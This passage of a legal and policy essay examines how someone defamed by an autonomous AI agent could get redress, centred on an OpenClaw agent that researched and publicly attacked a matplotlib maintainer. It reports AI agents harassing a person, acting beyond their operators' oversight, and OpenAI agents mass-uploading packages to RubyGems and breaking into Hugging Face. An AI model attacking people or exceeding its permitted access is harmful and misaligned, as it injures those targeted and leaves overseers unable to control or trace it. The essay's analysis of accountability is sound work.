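2. The host has 48 hours to forward the complaint to the poster. If it has no means of contacting the poster, it must remove the statement within the same period.
3. The poster has about five days to reply. A poster who wants the statement to stay up must give the host their full name and postal address.
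4. If the poster doesn't reply or leaves out those details, the host has 48 hours to remove the statement. If the poster does provide them, the host can leave it up. The host passes the details on only if the poster agrees, and otherwise the complainant can ask a court to order their disclosure.

With this approach, the victim gets either the post taken down or an operator who has identified themselves to the host. The host doesn't have to decide who is telling the truth. This deals with anonymous operators better than either Section 230 or a general rule that hosts must remove whatever they believe is false.

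The procedure's weakness is that the poster can lie. A host can disregard a name or address that is obviously false, but it doesn't have to check a plausible one. If the poster is an agent, the complaint might go to an inbox that only the agent reads, and a model can produce a believable name and address in seconds. The procedure can take about nine days, by which time most of a post's readers may have seen it. It also puts pressure on people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee exposing a dangerous employer, though an operator running an experiment has less need for anonymity.

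Section 5 would be of limited help against an American host. English courts hear defamation claims against defendants based abroad only where England is clearly the most appropriate place to sue. A 2010 US statute also bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment against an online service unless the judgment is consistent with Section 230.

### What Shambaugh could ask of GitHub

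Without a law that forces GitHub to act, someone in Shambaugh's position depends on the company's own rules. That person could start with the comment advertising the post, which matplotlib's maintainers could hide themselves because it appeared on the project's page. The blog belonged to MJ Rathbun's account, so only the operator, the agent or GitHub could remove it.

The next step would be to report the post and the account for harassment. In 2025, GitHub's policies described bullying and harassment as habitual badgering or intimidation of a specific person or group. One post and a link to it are not obviously habitual. Including the agent's log would strengthen the complaint, because the "Research the target" note and the plan to watch whether Shambaugh "doubles down" suggest a campaign. GitHub could still decide that the post was a rude but permissible complaint about how a project treats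 contributors.

GitHub's rules on machine accounts give a complainant a better argument. Its terms did not let bots register accounts, but they allowed a person to set up a "machine account" for automated tasks. That person had to accept the terms, give a valid email address and take responsibility for what the account did. A complainant could ask GitHub to check whether MJ Rathbun's account had such an owner. If the agent had registered itself, as its claim to have deployed itself might suggest, GitHub could close the account without deciding whether anything in the post was false. If the account had a human owner, GitHub could tell that person to remove the post or lose the account.

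But these terms are a contract between GitHub and the account's owner, and Shambaugh probably couldn't enforce them in court. GitHub wouldn't normally give him the owner's name without a court order or subpoena. It would be more likely to act on a copyright claim, because Section 230 doesn't limit intellectual property law and American hosts have strong legal reasons to act on copyright notices. Such a claim would work only if the agent had copied something he owned, such as a photograph he took. A person who knowingly makes a false copyright claim can be liable.

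The complainant should save the evidence before reporting anything, because a successful complaint can destroy it. When someone deletes a GitHub account, the projects and websites it owns disappear. Its comments on other people's projects remain, but under the name "ghost". Deleting MJ Rathbun's account would have removed the attack, the apology and the agent's log, and left matplotlib's developers with a comment that no longer showed which account had posted it.

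Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record, and so accepted that the post about him would stay up too. He used the account's activity as part of his case that no human was doing the work, because it showed that the original code change, the attack and the apology all came within one continuous 59-hour stretch. Some readers wrongly concluded from Ars Technica's retraction that the whole story was false, but they could still look at the account.

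A private copy would preserve some of this. Anyone can download a public GitHub project with its full history of changes. But the dates in that history come from the computer that made the changes, and its owner can alter them. Only GitHub has the server logs and sign-up details that might identify the operator, and it may not keep them indefinitely. GitHub's published policy was to preserve account records for 90 days when American law enforcement asked in a criminal investigation, which doesn't help someone planning a civil lawsuit. GitHub could reduce the conflict by hiding a disputed post and keeping the files and logs until any lawsuit ended, but other people could no longer check the post.

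## The view that no existing party can be made to answer

An operator can stay anonymous, the model provider may be impossible to identify, and Section 230 protects GitHub. A person attacked by an agent might blame these obstacles on bad luck or outdated laws. Some philosophers and researchers make the stronger claim that certain arrangements of people and machines leave nobody answerable, however hard anyone tries.

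### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He started from the principle that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they can control. An ordinary machine comes with a manual describing what it will do, so an operator who starts it accepts responsibility for the result. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. But nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. One of his examples is an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such machines to deserve the blame for what they do, and that society could not realistically give them up.

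Like the lift, an OpenClaw agent changes as it works. The underlying model ordinarily stays the same, but the soul document and memory files change. MJ Rathbun's operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" was added to the soul document.

However, the argument depends on supervision being impossible or too expensive. Matthias considered having a human expert check the output of a program that diagnoses lung cancer, but rejected the idea because the program was meant for places that had no expert. MJ Rathbun's operator faced no similar obstacle to reading a blog post, and gave up control that they could easily have kept. Matthias also conceded that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings. By the same reasoning, an operator can be responsible for deciding to let an agent publish unsupervised.

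Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argued that there are several responsibility gaps. One arises when nobody deserves blame, another when nobody can explain what happened, and another when the people building or using a system feel no duty to prevent harm. The operator's anonymous statement partly explained what happened, but it gave Shambaugh nobody to sue. Matthias later told The Irish Times (2023) that society would have to confront the big technology companies, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule", before the gap could close. His complaint is about the power of these companies and people, so it would also apply to machines that do not learn.

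### Seventeen conditions out of twenty

In *No One to Blame*, four researchers at the Technical University of Munich and the University of Kassel apply the stronger claim to AI agents. They define accountability as a relationship in which somebody has to explain their conduct, submit to judgment and face consequences. They argue that in some arrangements nobody available could fill that role, whereas most earlier research treats failures of accountability as obstacles that better standards or audits could remove.

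They searched one academic database, screened the 472 results, followed up citations, and analysed 15 papers. They then reanalysed 27 interviews from an earlier project with AI professionals, 13 of whom were technical specialists and the rest legal or sociotechnical specialists. They drew nine categories of unaccountability from this material, such as responsibility spread across many organisations, gaps in regulation, and an AI system's inability to suffer a penalty. The categories contain 20 conditions, each of which the researchers turned into a diagnostic question.

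When they applied the questions to OpenClaw, they found 17 of the 20 conditions. They found no evidence that people were deferring to the agent's judgment, describing it as too complex to govern, or putting profit ahead of accountability, though they note that their sources might not have included such evidence.

The researchers' most interesting finding is that the agent was the only identifiable actor. MJ Rathbun had a name, a GitHub account, a blog and an X account, while its operator stayed unidentifiable for over a week. OpenClaw's default template encourages this kind of persona and includes the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." People who came across the attack could see nobody else to hold responsible. The researchers also describe the agent's identity as human-passing, which is an exaggeration, because the agent's whole complaint was that matplotlib had rejected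 it for being an AI. But they are right that only the agent was visible, and the operator's eventual statement did little to change this because it was anonymous.

The count of 17 deserves less weight. One researcher coded all the interviews and the others reviewed the categories in regular meetings, which is a reasonable way to build a list of things to look for. But the paper reports no check on whether a second person would answer the 20 questions about OpenClaw the same way. The answers rest on OpenClaw's documentation, Shambaugh's account and a security analysis, all of them public. The researchers acknowledge that they may have found so many conditions partly because they chose an unusually autonomous system.

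Some of the questions also have little bearing on whether a victim can get redress. Any AI system would fail the ones about whether it is a legal person, a natural person, or able to learn from consequences. Air Canada's chatbot would have failed all three, but the airline still had to pay Jake Moffatt. Other answers result from somebody's choices. The researchers found that the attack appeared faster than any human could intervene, but that was because the operator had not required the agent to wait for approval. They also cite OpenClaw's licence, which disclaims all liability, but Shambaugh never agreed to it.

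The researchers accept that new rules could in principle remove most of the conditions. They regard accountability as unachievable only where it requires something no AI system has, such as the ability to experience punishment. In those cases, they suggest restricting the use of such systems or making humans liable regardless of fault. Their strongest claim is that nobody can make the agent itself answer. This is true, but it does not change the operator's responsibility, which one of their interviewees compared to a dog owner's liability for a bite.

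### Anonymity or autonomy

The same gap arose in *Zeran* without any AI, because the poster stayed anonymous and the law protected AOL. If MJ Rathbun's operator had given a real name, Shambaugh would have had someone to sue and, as a private individual, a reasonable argument that the operator was negligent. For someone in his position, the gap comes mostly from rules that let people run agents anonymously.

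Autonomy does create a further problem for public figures. A public figure could learn the operator's name and still lose the case, because actual malice is very hard to prove against someone who never read the post.

Courts could narrow the accountability gap for private individuals without creating a new kind of defendant. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that negligence law cover economic and emotional injuries that a model causes by behaving much like a human who commits a serious wrong. Courts would also borrow the "malfunction doctrine" from product liability, which lets a plaintiff infer a defect from the way a product failed, without identifying the exact fault. That would help someone who cannot explain why a model invented an accusation about them, though it would not help them find an anonymous operator.

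### Delaware's plan for companies run by AI

Other proposals would create a new source of payment. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for robots, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. The EU never created that status.

Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies, is now considering something similar. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 14 July 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. John Nay founded Norm Ai, the company leading the project with the state, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They argue that a legal identity would create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Without one, they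 expect autonomous businesses to move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach.

Under a draft bill of 2 June, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), an AI agent would manage a company, but the company would be the legal person, able to own property, sue and be sued. A public filing would name its single owner, called the member. Such companies would exist only within a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which a state committee could exempt participants from particular rules. Each test could last up to two years.

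Someone defamed by an AIC's agent would sue the company, which would pay from its own funds. Under the draft, the company's assets would have to exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State. Insurance would be optional.

If the company had enough capital when the agent acted, its member would not be liable under agency law or merely because the company was their instrument. That would remove the main argument for holding operators responsible, which is that an agent is its operator's tool. The bill's principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that the AIC works like any limited liability company, which people form so that they are not automatically liable for the company's debts.

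Despite the shield, members would be liable if they used the company to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, or if they allowed business that they knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. If MJ Rathbun had belonged to an AIC formed to fix scientific software, Shambaugh could have argued that attacking maintainers was outside that purpose. The draft also preserves members' liability under other laws for their own conduct, so the shield might not block a claim that a member negligently left the agent unsupervised.

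The outcome is less clear if the damages exceed the company's money. The member must add whatever capital the company needs to stay adequately capitalised, and creditors may enforce that duty. A large judgment would leave the company short of capital, so, read literally, the duty would require the member to cover it. But another section protects the member from the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", and a court would have to reconcile the two provisions. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, notes that law professor Ann Lipton also questions whether the shield would work. Jenkins's own objection is that nobody should want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

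The draft presumes that an AIC knows any fact its agent possesses or can derive from its training and abilities, and that the agent intended its acts and their foreseeable consequences. This provision might help a plaintiff when nobody at the company had read the agent's post. If courts applied it to defamation, the company could not easily plead ignorance of what its agent had written. A public figure probably couldn't rely on the presumption alone, because the Constitution requires convincing proof of actual malice.

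The draft does much less for people whom an AIC only writes about. An AIC would have to tell the businesses it deals with who its owner is, that the owner has a liability shield, and how to complain, but it would not have to tell the subject of a blog post any of this or put its name on the post. An operator who wanted to stay anonymous would not apply to join the sandbox.

Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the bill, and a state representative told Spotlight Delaware that legislators would not consider it until 2027. On 26 October, James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own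 legal identity* points out a conflict of interest, because the proposal came jointly from an official who would run the programme and the founder of the company building it.

By contrast, Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny legal personhood to AI, along with animals and parts of the natural environment. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025, House Bill 469, would also declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from managing companies, and hold their owners or users responsible for harm. Under such laws, the operator would still have to pay a defamed person, but the laws don't help that person find the operator or ensure that the operator has any money. It is unclear whether they would affect a Delaware AIC, because the legal person there is the company, not the AI.

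### Insurance, bonds and funds

Matthias noted that when an accident is nobody's fault, society often spreads the cost through insurance and taxes. Lawmakers could do the same for harm caused by AI agents without giving the agents any legal status.

If every operator had to carry liability insurance, the insurer would pay the defamed person, normally after a judgment or settlement. This would shield the operator from most of the cost, but insurers could charge more or refuse cover when an agent publishes about people without human review. Insurers would pay only if the operator was liable, so a public figure who could not prove actual malice would still get nothing. Insurers may also be unwilling to offer this cover. A Claims Journal headline in July 2026 reported insurers' growing interest in excluding AI risks from policies, and The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* describes the AIC as an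 entirely new challenge for companies that insure directors and officers. People who run agents anonymously would probably go uninsured, as some drivers do.

A bond would require the operator to deposit money before the agent could publish, or to pay a surety company to guarantee the amount. A defamed person who won their case could collect up to the amount of the bond. A surety can normally recover what it pays from its customer, so the operator would still be responsible for the loss. A cash deposit held by GitHub or a model provider would be available even if the operator had given a false name. However, a deposit large enough to cover a serious claim would stop many students and volunteers from running harmless agents. A host could require a bond in its terms of service, but a state that required payment before publication would face a free-speech challenge.

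A compensation fund could pay even if nobody ever found the operator. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau does this for people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers, using a levy on motor insurers. A fund for victims of AI agents could collect its levy from model providers and hosts, who would presumably pass it on to their customers through higher prices. Careful operators would then be paying for harm caused by careless ones, though the fund could take over a victim's claim and sue the responsible operator if they were later identified.

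Defamation would be harder for a fund to handle than road accidents. A hospital can confirm a broken leg, but the fund would have to decide whether an accusation was false with the operator absent and evidence only from the complainant. It would also be open to fraud, since anyone could have an agent defame them and then claim compensation. The fund could limit these problems by paying modest sums, and only for falsehoods it could check against official records, such as an invented criminal conviction. Shambaugh would probably have received nothing under that rule, because the agent mostly attacked his motives.

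## Can the operator be found, and can it be shown what the operator did?

Someone who wants damages from an agent's operator has to find out who the operator is and then show a court what that person did. Evidence that helps with one of these tasks often doesn't help with the other. A billing address, for example, can identify a customer without showing who wanted a particular post. Some operators are known by name, such as the operator of Tom, an agent that edited Wikipedia. The operator of another agent, MJ Rathbun, has described their own conduct in fairly close detail but has not given their name.

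The operator might have ordered the attack, approved a draft, found the post later and left it up, or never looked at it. The difference matters most to a public figure, who would have to prove actual malice.

### The 59-hour run

After Shambaugh asked readers for help studying the agent's behaviour, Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet showing how to extract an account's activity from GitHub. Shambaugh collected a fuller set of data and published it. The agent's account had been active from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, at regular intervals through the day and night. The attack came about eight hours into this 59-hour run.

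One person could not have kept that up by hand, so software was doing most of the work. Shambaugh also thinks a human could not have researched his history and published posts of about 1,000 words back to back as fast as the agent did.

But none of this rules out a brief order from a human. An operator's messages to an OpenClaw agent don't appear on GitHub, so if the operator had written "go after this guy" in the seventh hour, the public record would look the same.

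Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, which can sometimes hint at where a person lives. He concluded that the pattern mostly reflected when Americans were awake, because the agent was often replying to other people. The profile picture didn't help identify the operator either. A reader ran a reverse image search and found that the picture showed Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943. The name is presumably a joke about OpenClaw's lobster theme.

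### Style, punctuation and matching documents

The agent's posts have many features common in AI-written text, including long dashes, bold type, headings, lists and short questions that introduce the next point. The operator's statement has spelling mistakes and a distinct voice, and it tends to digress. Shambaugh also noticed that the agent's posts use straight apostrophes, while the operator's statement uses the curly ones that word processors insert. This suggests that somebody wrote the statement in a word processor and pasted it in.

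These clues are good evidence that the attack and the statement were written in different ways, the attack probably by a model and the statement probably by a person. They can't show who wanted the attack written, because a model uses the same dashes and headings whether it was told to attack someone or did so unprompted. Punctuation is also easy to fake, though it is hard to see why anyone would plan a difference in apostrophes that almost no reader would notice.

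The operator's statement and a post by the agent both include the soul document, and the copies match except that the agent's lacks the last several lines. The match confirms less than it seems to, because the operator controlled the account that published both. Shambaugh had asked for the file's history, which, unlike a single copy, would show when each line changed and might show whether the operator or the agent changed it.

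Shambaugh had also suggested a way for the operator to prove ownership without giving a name. The operator would send him a unique key in a private message and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts, which only someone who controlled the account could do. The operator's statement appeared on the agent's blog, which is similar proof of control. But it proves control only on the day the statement appeared, and it can't show what the operator typed on 11 February.

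### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh sorted the possibilities into three scenarios and gave each a probability.

He thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent acted autonomously, researching, writing and publishing the attack without anyone telling it to or approving the result. Besides the evidence above, he points out that the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd behaviour for a troll. The attack also stayed up after the apology, which suggests that no human was paying attention. He considers two versions of this scenario. In one, the operator wrote a combative soul document and carelessly let the agent run. In the other, the agent gradually edited itself into a combative character, perhaps influenced by its early time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. He thinks the truth is somewhere between the two.

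Shambaugh puts the probability at 20% that the operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it. The operator is anonymous, had good reason to play down their part, and could have invented the whole account. They could message the agent throughout the 59 hours, and they waited six days to come forward. They may also have had a financial motive, since somebody created a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN an hour or two after the story became popular on the forum Hacker News, though Shambaugh thinks opportunistic strangers were more likely responsible.

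The last 5% is for the possibility that a human was pretending to be an AI. Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack like this by a real agent. He also cites an early Tsinghua University study estimating that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, though he notes that this figure may include people who merely prompted their agents.

The technical evidence does much more to rule out a human impostor than to show whether the agent acted under orders or alone. The long run, the speed and the writing style fit both of those scenarios equally well. To choose between them, Shambaugh has to rely on the operator's denial, the agent's unreliable comments about its instructions, and a judgement about how trolls behave. One reader of his fourth post thought the attack departed too far from the tone of the agent's other posts, and suspected instead that the operator had identified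 with the character and taken the rejection personally. That is possible, but the agent's other posts were mostly about code, and a change of tone after a rejection doesn't require a human. Shambaugh's 75% seems reasonable as a personal estimate, but not as a measurement.

The exact scenario matters in a lawsuit. Shambaugh may be right that it doesn't matter for policy, because personalised attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace either way, but an American civil plaintiff generally has to show that a claim is more likely than not, and proving actual malice requires even clearer evidence. By Shambaugh's figures, there is only a 25% chance that any human knew what the post contained before it went up, so a plaintiff who had to prove such knowledge would lose. A plaintiff could instead allege that the operator carelessly left the agent unsupervised, and rely on the operator's own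 account.

### What the model providers' records could add

The agent's model provider might have the best independent evidence of what the operator did. Each request an OpenClaw agent sends to its model normally includes the recent conversation. If the operator ordered the attack in that conversation, the order would probably be in the request that produced the post. If the operator gave no order, the request might show that too.

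MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several providers, so each received only some of the text the agent sent. One company might have seen the operator's instructions, which described an ordinary coding agent, while another saw the draft, a rude blog post about a stranger. Neither would necessarily have noticed anything alarming. GitHub doesn't record which model wrote a post, so a plaintiff would have to ask every large provider to search its logs, and few providers would agree without a court order.

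The plaintiff would also have to ask quickly, because providers commonly delete business customers' prompts within about a month. Some customers can arrange for the provider to keep no prompts at all. About six days of that month had passed by the time the operator came forward.

### From an account name to a person in the United States

Neither the clues nor the operator's statement revealed a name, so the remaining way to identify the operator is through the courts. In MJ Rathbun's case, the process would go roughly as follows.

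1. **Preserve the evidence.** The plaintiff saves the post, its address and its date, and asks GitHub and any likely model provider to keep their records. A company that isn't part of the lawsuit usually has no duty to comply until it receives a subpoena or court order.
2. **Sue "John Doe".** American courts allow a lawsuit against an unnamed defendant. The plaintiff generally can't wait long, because California and New York allow only one year to sue for defamation. Under that limit, time to sue over the attack on Shambaugh runs out in February 2027. California lets a plaintiff fill in the name later, but some courts treat that as a new claim that may arrive too late.
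3. **Subpoena the host.** GitHub could be asked for the account's email address, any payment details, and the internet addresses from which someone logged in. If the lawsuit is in another state, a California court can issue the subpoena.
4. **Follow the records.** An internet address leads to a broadband company or to a business that rents out servers, and an email address leads to an email company. Each needs its own subpoena. A model provider may have a card number, which leads to a bank.
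5. **Name the operator and ask for their files.** Once the operator is a defendant, the court can order them to hand over the agent's conversation records, the soul document's history and their own messages.

The last step could show what the operator did. OpenClaw keeps its data on the operator's computer, so the operator has the most complete records and can delete them. People who expect a lawsuit have a duty to preserve evidence, and a judge can punish them for destroying it. If the judge finds that they destroyed it to keep it from the other side, the jury may be allowed to assume that the lost files were damaging. An anonymous operator who expects never to be found has little reason to worry about these penalties.

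Prompts may be hard to get any other way. The federal Stored Communications Act lets communications companies give subscriber details to private litigants but generally forbids them to hand over the contents of users' messages. It is unsettled whether the Act covers instructions sent to a language model.

Many state courts will not allow the third step until the plaintiff shows that the claim has some substance. The leading test comes from *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), in which a software company wanted to identify people who had criticised it on a Yahoo message board. A New Jersey appeal court required the plaintiff to try to notify the anonymous poster, quote the exact statements it was suing over, state a valid claim and produce evidence for each part of it. The judge then weighs the strength of the case and the need for the name against the poster's right to speak anonymously. The company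 lost because it had not shown that the messages harmed it.

Delaware's Supreme Court simplified the test in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005). Patrick Cahill, a town councilman, wanted to identify a blogger who had written about his "mental deterioration". He had the blogger's IP address and needed Comcast, the broadband company, to match it to a customer. The court kept the notice requirement but dropped the separate weighing step. A plaintiff must produce enough evidence to get to trial on each element of the claim that is within their control to prove. Public figures don't have to prove actual malice at this stage, since they can hardly show what an unknown person believed. Cahill still lost, because the court thought no reasonable reader would take the remarks as statements of fact.

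Both cases suggest that someone in Shambaugh's position would have a weak defamation claim, and that a judge could refuse to identify the operator for the same reasons. Most of the agent's post is opinion, as was the criticism of Cahill, and Shambaugh thinks his quick rebuttal has limited the damage, which makes harm harder to show. In *Krinsky v. Doe 6* (2008), an executive sued in Florida and subpoenaed Yahoo in California, and a California appeal court blocked the subpoena because the crude insults about her were not factual claims. If an anonymous speaker gets such a subpoena blocked and the plaintiff in the out-of-state lawsuit has not shown a plausible case, California also makes the plaintiff pay the speaker's legal fees.

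An invented accusation of faking benchmark results would have a much better chance, because the plaintiff could disprove it with their own data.

Plaintiffs often satisfy the notice requirement by posting a message where the anonymous speaker will see it. The agent MJ Rathbun checked its mentions on a schedule, so it would probably read the notice before its operator did, and it might answer without telling anyone. A careful judge would want the host to email the account's owner as well, though that inbox may also belong to the agent.

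### The English route, and what unmasking costs

English courts can make a third party identify a wrongdoer through an order named after *Norwich Pharmacal v Customs and Excise* (1973). In that case, a drug company knew that somebody was importing a chemical in breach of its patent, but only the customs authorities knew who. The House of Lords held that a person who gets mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing, even innocently, can have a duty to identify the wrongdoer. An applicant must show that there was arguably a wrong, that they need the information to pursue it, and that the respondent was involved in some way and is likely to have the information. The court also considers whether disclosure would be proportionate.

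In *Sheffield Wednesday v Hargreaves* (2007), officials of a football club wanted the names of fans who had posted about them on a website. The judge ordered the site to identify the fans who had made the more serious accusations, but not those whose posts were merely abusive or would be taken as jokes. If a court treated MJ Rathbun's post similarly, the lines about insecurity and a "little fiefdom" would probably not be enough to justify an order identifying the operator.

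An English order has limited force against GitHub in California. A claimant could instead use a federal statute that lets American courts gather evidence for foreign lawsuits. People in other countries regularly use it to identify anonymous posters through California technology companies, but the court may still apply American protections for anonymous speech.

The time and expense depend mainly on whether anyone objects. As a rough guide, an uncontested American subpoena takes a month or two and costs a few thousand dollars in legal fees, and the plaintiff will usually need at least two, one after the other. A contested one can take a year or more and cost tens of thousands. In *Hadley v. Doe*, a candidate for an Illinois county board sought to identify someone who had insinuated in a newspaper's comments in December 2011 that he was a child abuser. The state's Supreme Court upheld the order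 for Comcast to identify the subscriber in June 2015. An unopposed English application can be finished within weeks for several thousand pounds, but the applicant normally also has to pay the website's reasonable costs and try to recover them from the wrongdoer later.

This might be worthwhile for someone with a strong claim and a large loss, but for a volunteer with a weak claim and no lost income, it would probably cost more than the lawsuit could bring in. No reported order in either country appears to have identified an AI agent's operator.

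### Where the trail breaks

The most common obstacle is that companies delete their records. Broadband companies reassign internet addresses and keep records of who had each one for a limited time, often some months. If a plaintiff takes half a year to get GitHub's records, the broadband company may have already deleted its own.

An operator can also route traffic through a privacy service that keeps no logs, or rent a server from a company abroad that ignores American subpoenas. They can open an email account without giving a name and pay with cryptocurrency. These methods have protected anonymous human posters for years, but they take effort, and a hobbyist running an experiment may not have bothered. When Shambaugh called the agent "untraceable", he meant that he and the public had no way to identify its operator, and nobody has publicly tested whether a court could.

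Running the model at home removes the model provider, and with it the billing details and the only copy of the prompts outside the operator's control. This makes it harder to prove what the operator did, but GitHub still records where the account logs in from. An operator who also uses a privacy service, which makes them harder to identify, and wipes the computer may leave nothing for a court to find, unless hosts start to demand technical credentials that tie an agent to a person.

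### How researchers traced agents to OpenAI

In September 2026, outside researchers traced two large batches of agent activity to OpenAI. The investigations show how much outsiders can learn from public evidence about who runs an agent, although these agents had not defamed anyone.

In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026) report finding about 18,000 posts on a German-language wiki that people had edited only 20 times in a decade. Agents used the posts to share answers to a timed web-research task. TechSpot lists the evidence that pointed to OpenAI: names that looked like OpenAI's, traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud, page requests from ChatGPT, and visits from internet addresses that OpenAI owns.

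Most of these clues are weak on their own. Anyone can choose a name or rent a server from Azure. According to OpenAI's documentation, its ChatGPT-User program may visit a web page when a user asks ChatGPT a question, so a request from that program could come from any ChatGPT user. OpenAI also tells site owners that its published addresses identify traffic from its network, "not a specific user or workspace".

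The timing of the visits is stronger evidence. The wiki publishes its visitors' internet addresses, and the first ones related to OpenAI appeared on 21 June. The agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days but stopped on 22 June. On 26 June, the wiki had visits from 33 OpenAI-related addresses. Von Arx and colleagues infer that OpenAI's staff found the wiki and then stopped the agents. The agents' task might have been due to end on 22 June anyway, but that would not explain why so many people from one company visited an obscure German wiki later that week.

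A week after the wiki report, three of its four authors published *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026). It examines more than 2,000 packages that agents uploaded over two days in May to RubyGems, the main library of shared code for the Ruby programming language. RubyGems closed new registrations for four days to stop the uploads. Security companies studied the packages at the time but could not work out why anyone would put so much effort into collecting council documents that were already public.

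Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, 15 gave "oai" as their author, and one listed a contact address beginning "openaixyz". Pangram, an AI-writing detector, rated the samples the researchers gave it as entirely AI-generated. This rating suggests a model wrote them but can't show whose agent it was.

The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) quotes the report's findings that the agents that uploaded packages in June were retrieving 49 of the same files as the wiki agents, and that 1,397 packages mentioned a page-reading service the wiki agents had used heavily. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds the similarity to the wiki agents the most convincing clue. He is right to prefer it to the names, because someone trying to blame OpenAI could easily have put "oai" in a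 package's name, but to copy the wiki agents' file retrievals in June, they would have had to know about a swarm of agents that nobody reported until September.

### What OpenAI confirmed

In both cases OpenAI confirmed its agents' involvement only after the story was public. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, writes that Reuters first reported the wiki incident, citing unnamed employees who said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Its public statement, printed in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, did not give the date it learned of the incident. The company wrote that it had considered the episode "an instance of misalignment similar to the ones we'd shared". It added that the field had no clear standard for reporting such events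 and promised to publish a framework within weeks.

OpenAI also confirmed that its agents were involved at RubyGems and called their work benign, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*. RubyGems said it could not tell who had written the packages. Willison objected that OpenAI had apparently not told RubyGems before the report came out. He reasoned that the company either couldn't find the incident in its own logs or had found it and decided not to disclose it.

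Those admissions established who ran the agents, but not what anyone at OpenAI had ordered, approved or ignored. The researchers could read what the agents posted, but not the instructions they received or the reasoning their models produced, and they didn't know whether the wiki task was part of training or testing. OpenAI's description of the work as benign is therefore no easier for outsiders to check than the denials of MJ Rathbun's operator. It would be easier to check in court, because OpenAI has an address and lawyers, and a judge could order it to produce its internal records.

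The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to regulators, but not to the people affected. Nolan reports that the European Commission had received a report on the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that such reports go to the authorities, not the public, and that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't clearly fit any category in the EU's code of practice. A false article about one person might not fit either.

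The investigators also had advantages that the subject of a single blog post would lack. They could compare thousands of posts and packages, and the agents had used a recognisable label. Even so, the RubyGems packages were not attributed until four months after they were uploaded. Within hours of the wiki report, volunteers had started looking for other sites where the same kinds of agents had posted, and one of them found the RubyGems packages. By 10 September they had found likely activity on at least 14 sites. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), they could read the posts on most of these sites but could not trace them to any company.

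OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face had its own servers to examine and quickly suspected an autonomous agent, but it didn't know whose agent it was until the following week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A volunteer who finds an article about themselves on a stranger's blog has much less evidence to examine.

### The case for leaving operators anonymous

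American law protects anonymous speech because people with something important to say may reasonably fear the consequences. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court overturned a fine against a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets opposing a school tax. Unmasking orders can also be abused, and tests like *Dendrite* exist largely to prevent this. For example, a company can sue its anonymous critics with no intention of going to trial, use a subpoena to learn which of them are employees, fire them and drop the case.

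People who publish through agents face the same danger. A hospital worker might use an agent to publish evidence of unsafe treatment, partly because the model's prose would hide their writing style. If courts gave operators less protection than other speakers, the hospital could identify the worker just by pointing out that a machine had written the article.

MJ Rathbun's operator has a weaker claim to anonymity because, by their own account, they did not write the attack, ask for it or read it. It is hard for an operator to argue that a court should protect their right to say something anonymously when they deny having said it. Claiming the post as their own speech would strengthen that argument but weaken their defence to the lawsuit. An operator who denies writing the post could still argue that they chose to run an anonymous publication. Courts don't appear to have decided whether that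 is enough, and they may never need to if they apply the ordinary tests. Those tests already protect the hospital worker, whose employer would have to produce evidence that the article was false, and they allow the operator to be identified when an agent has invented a crime.

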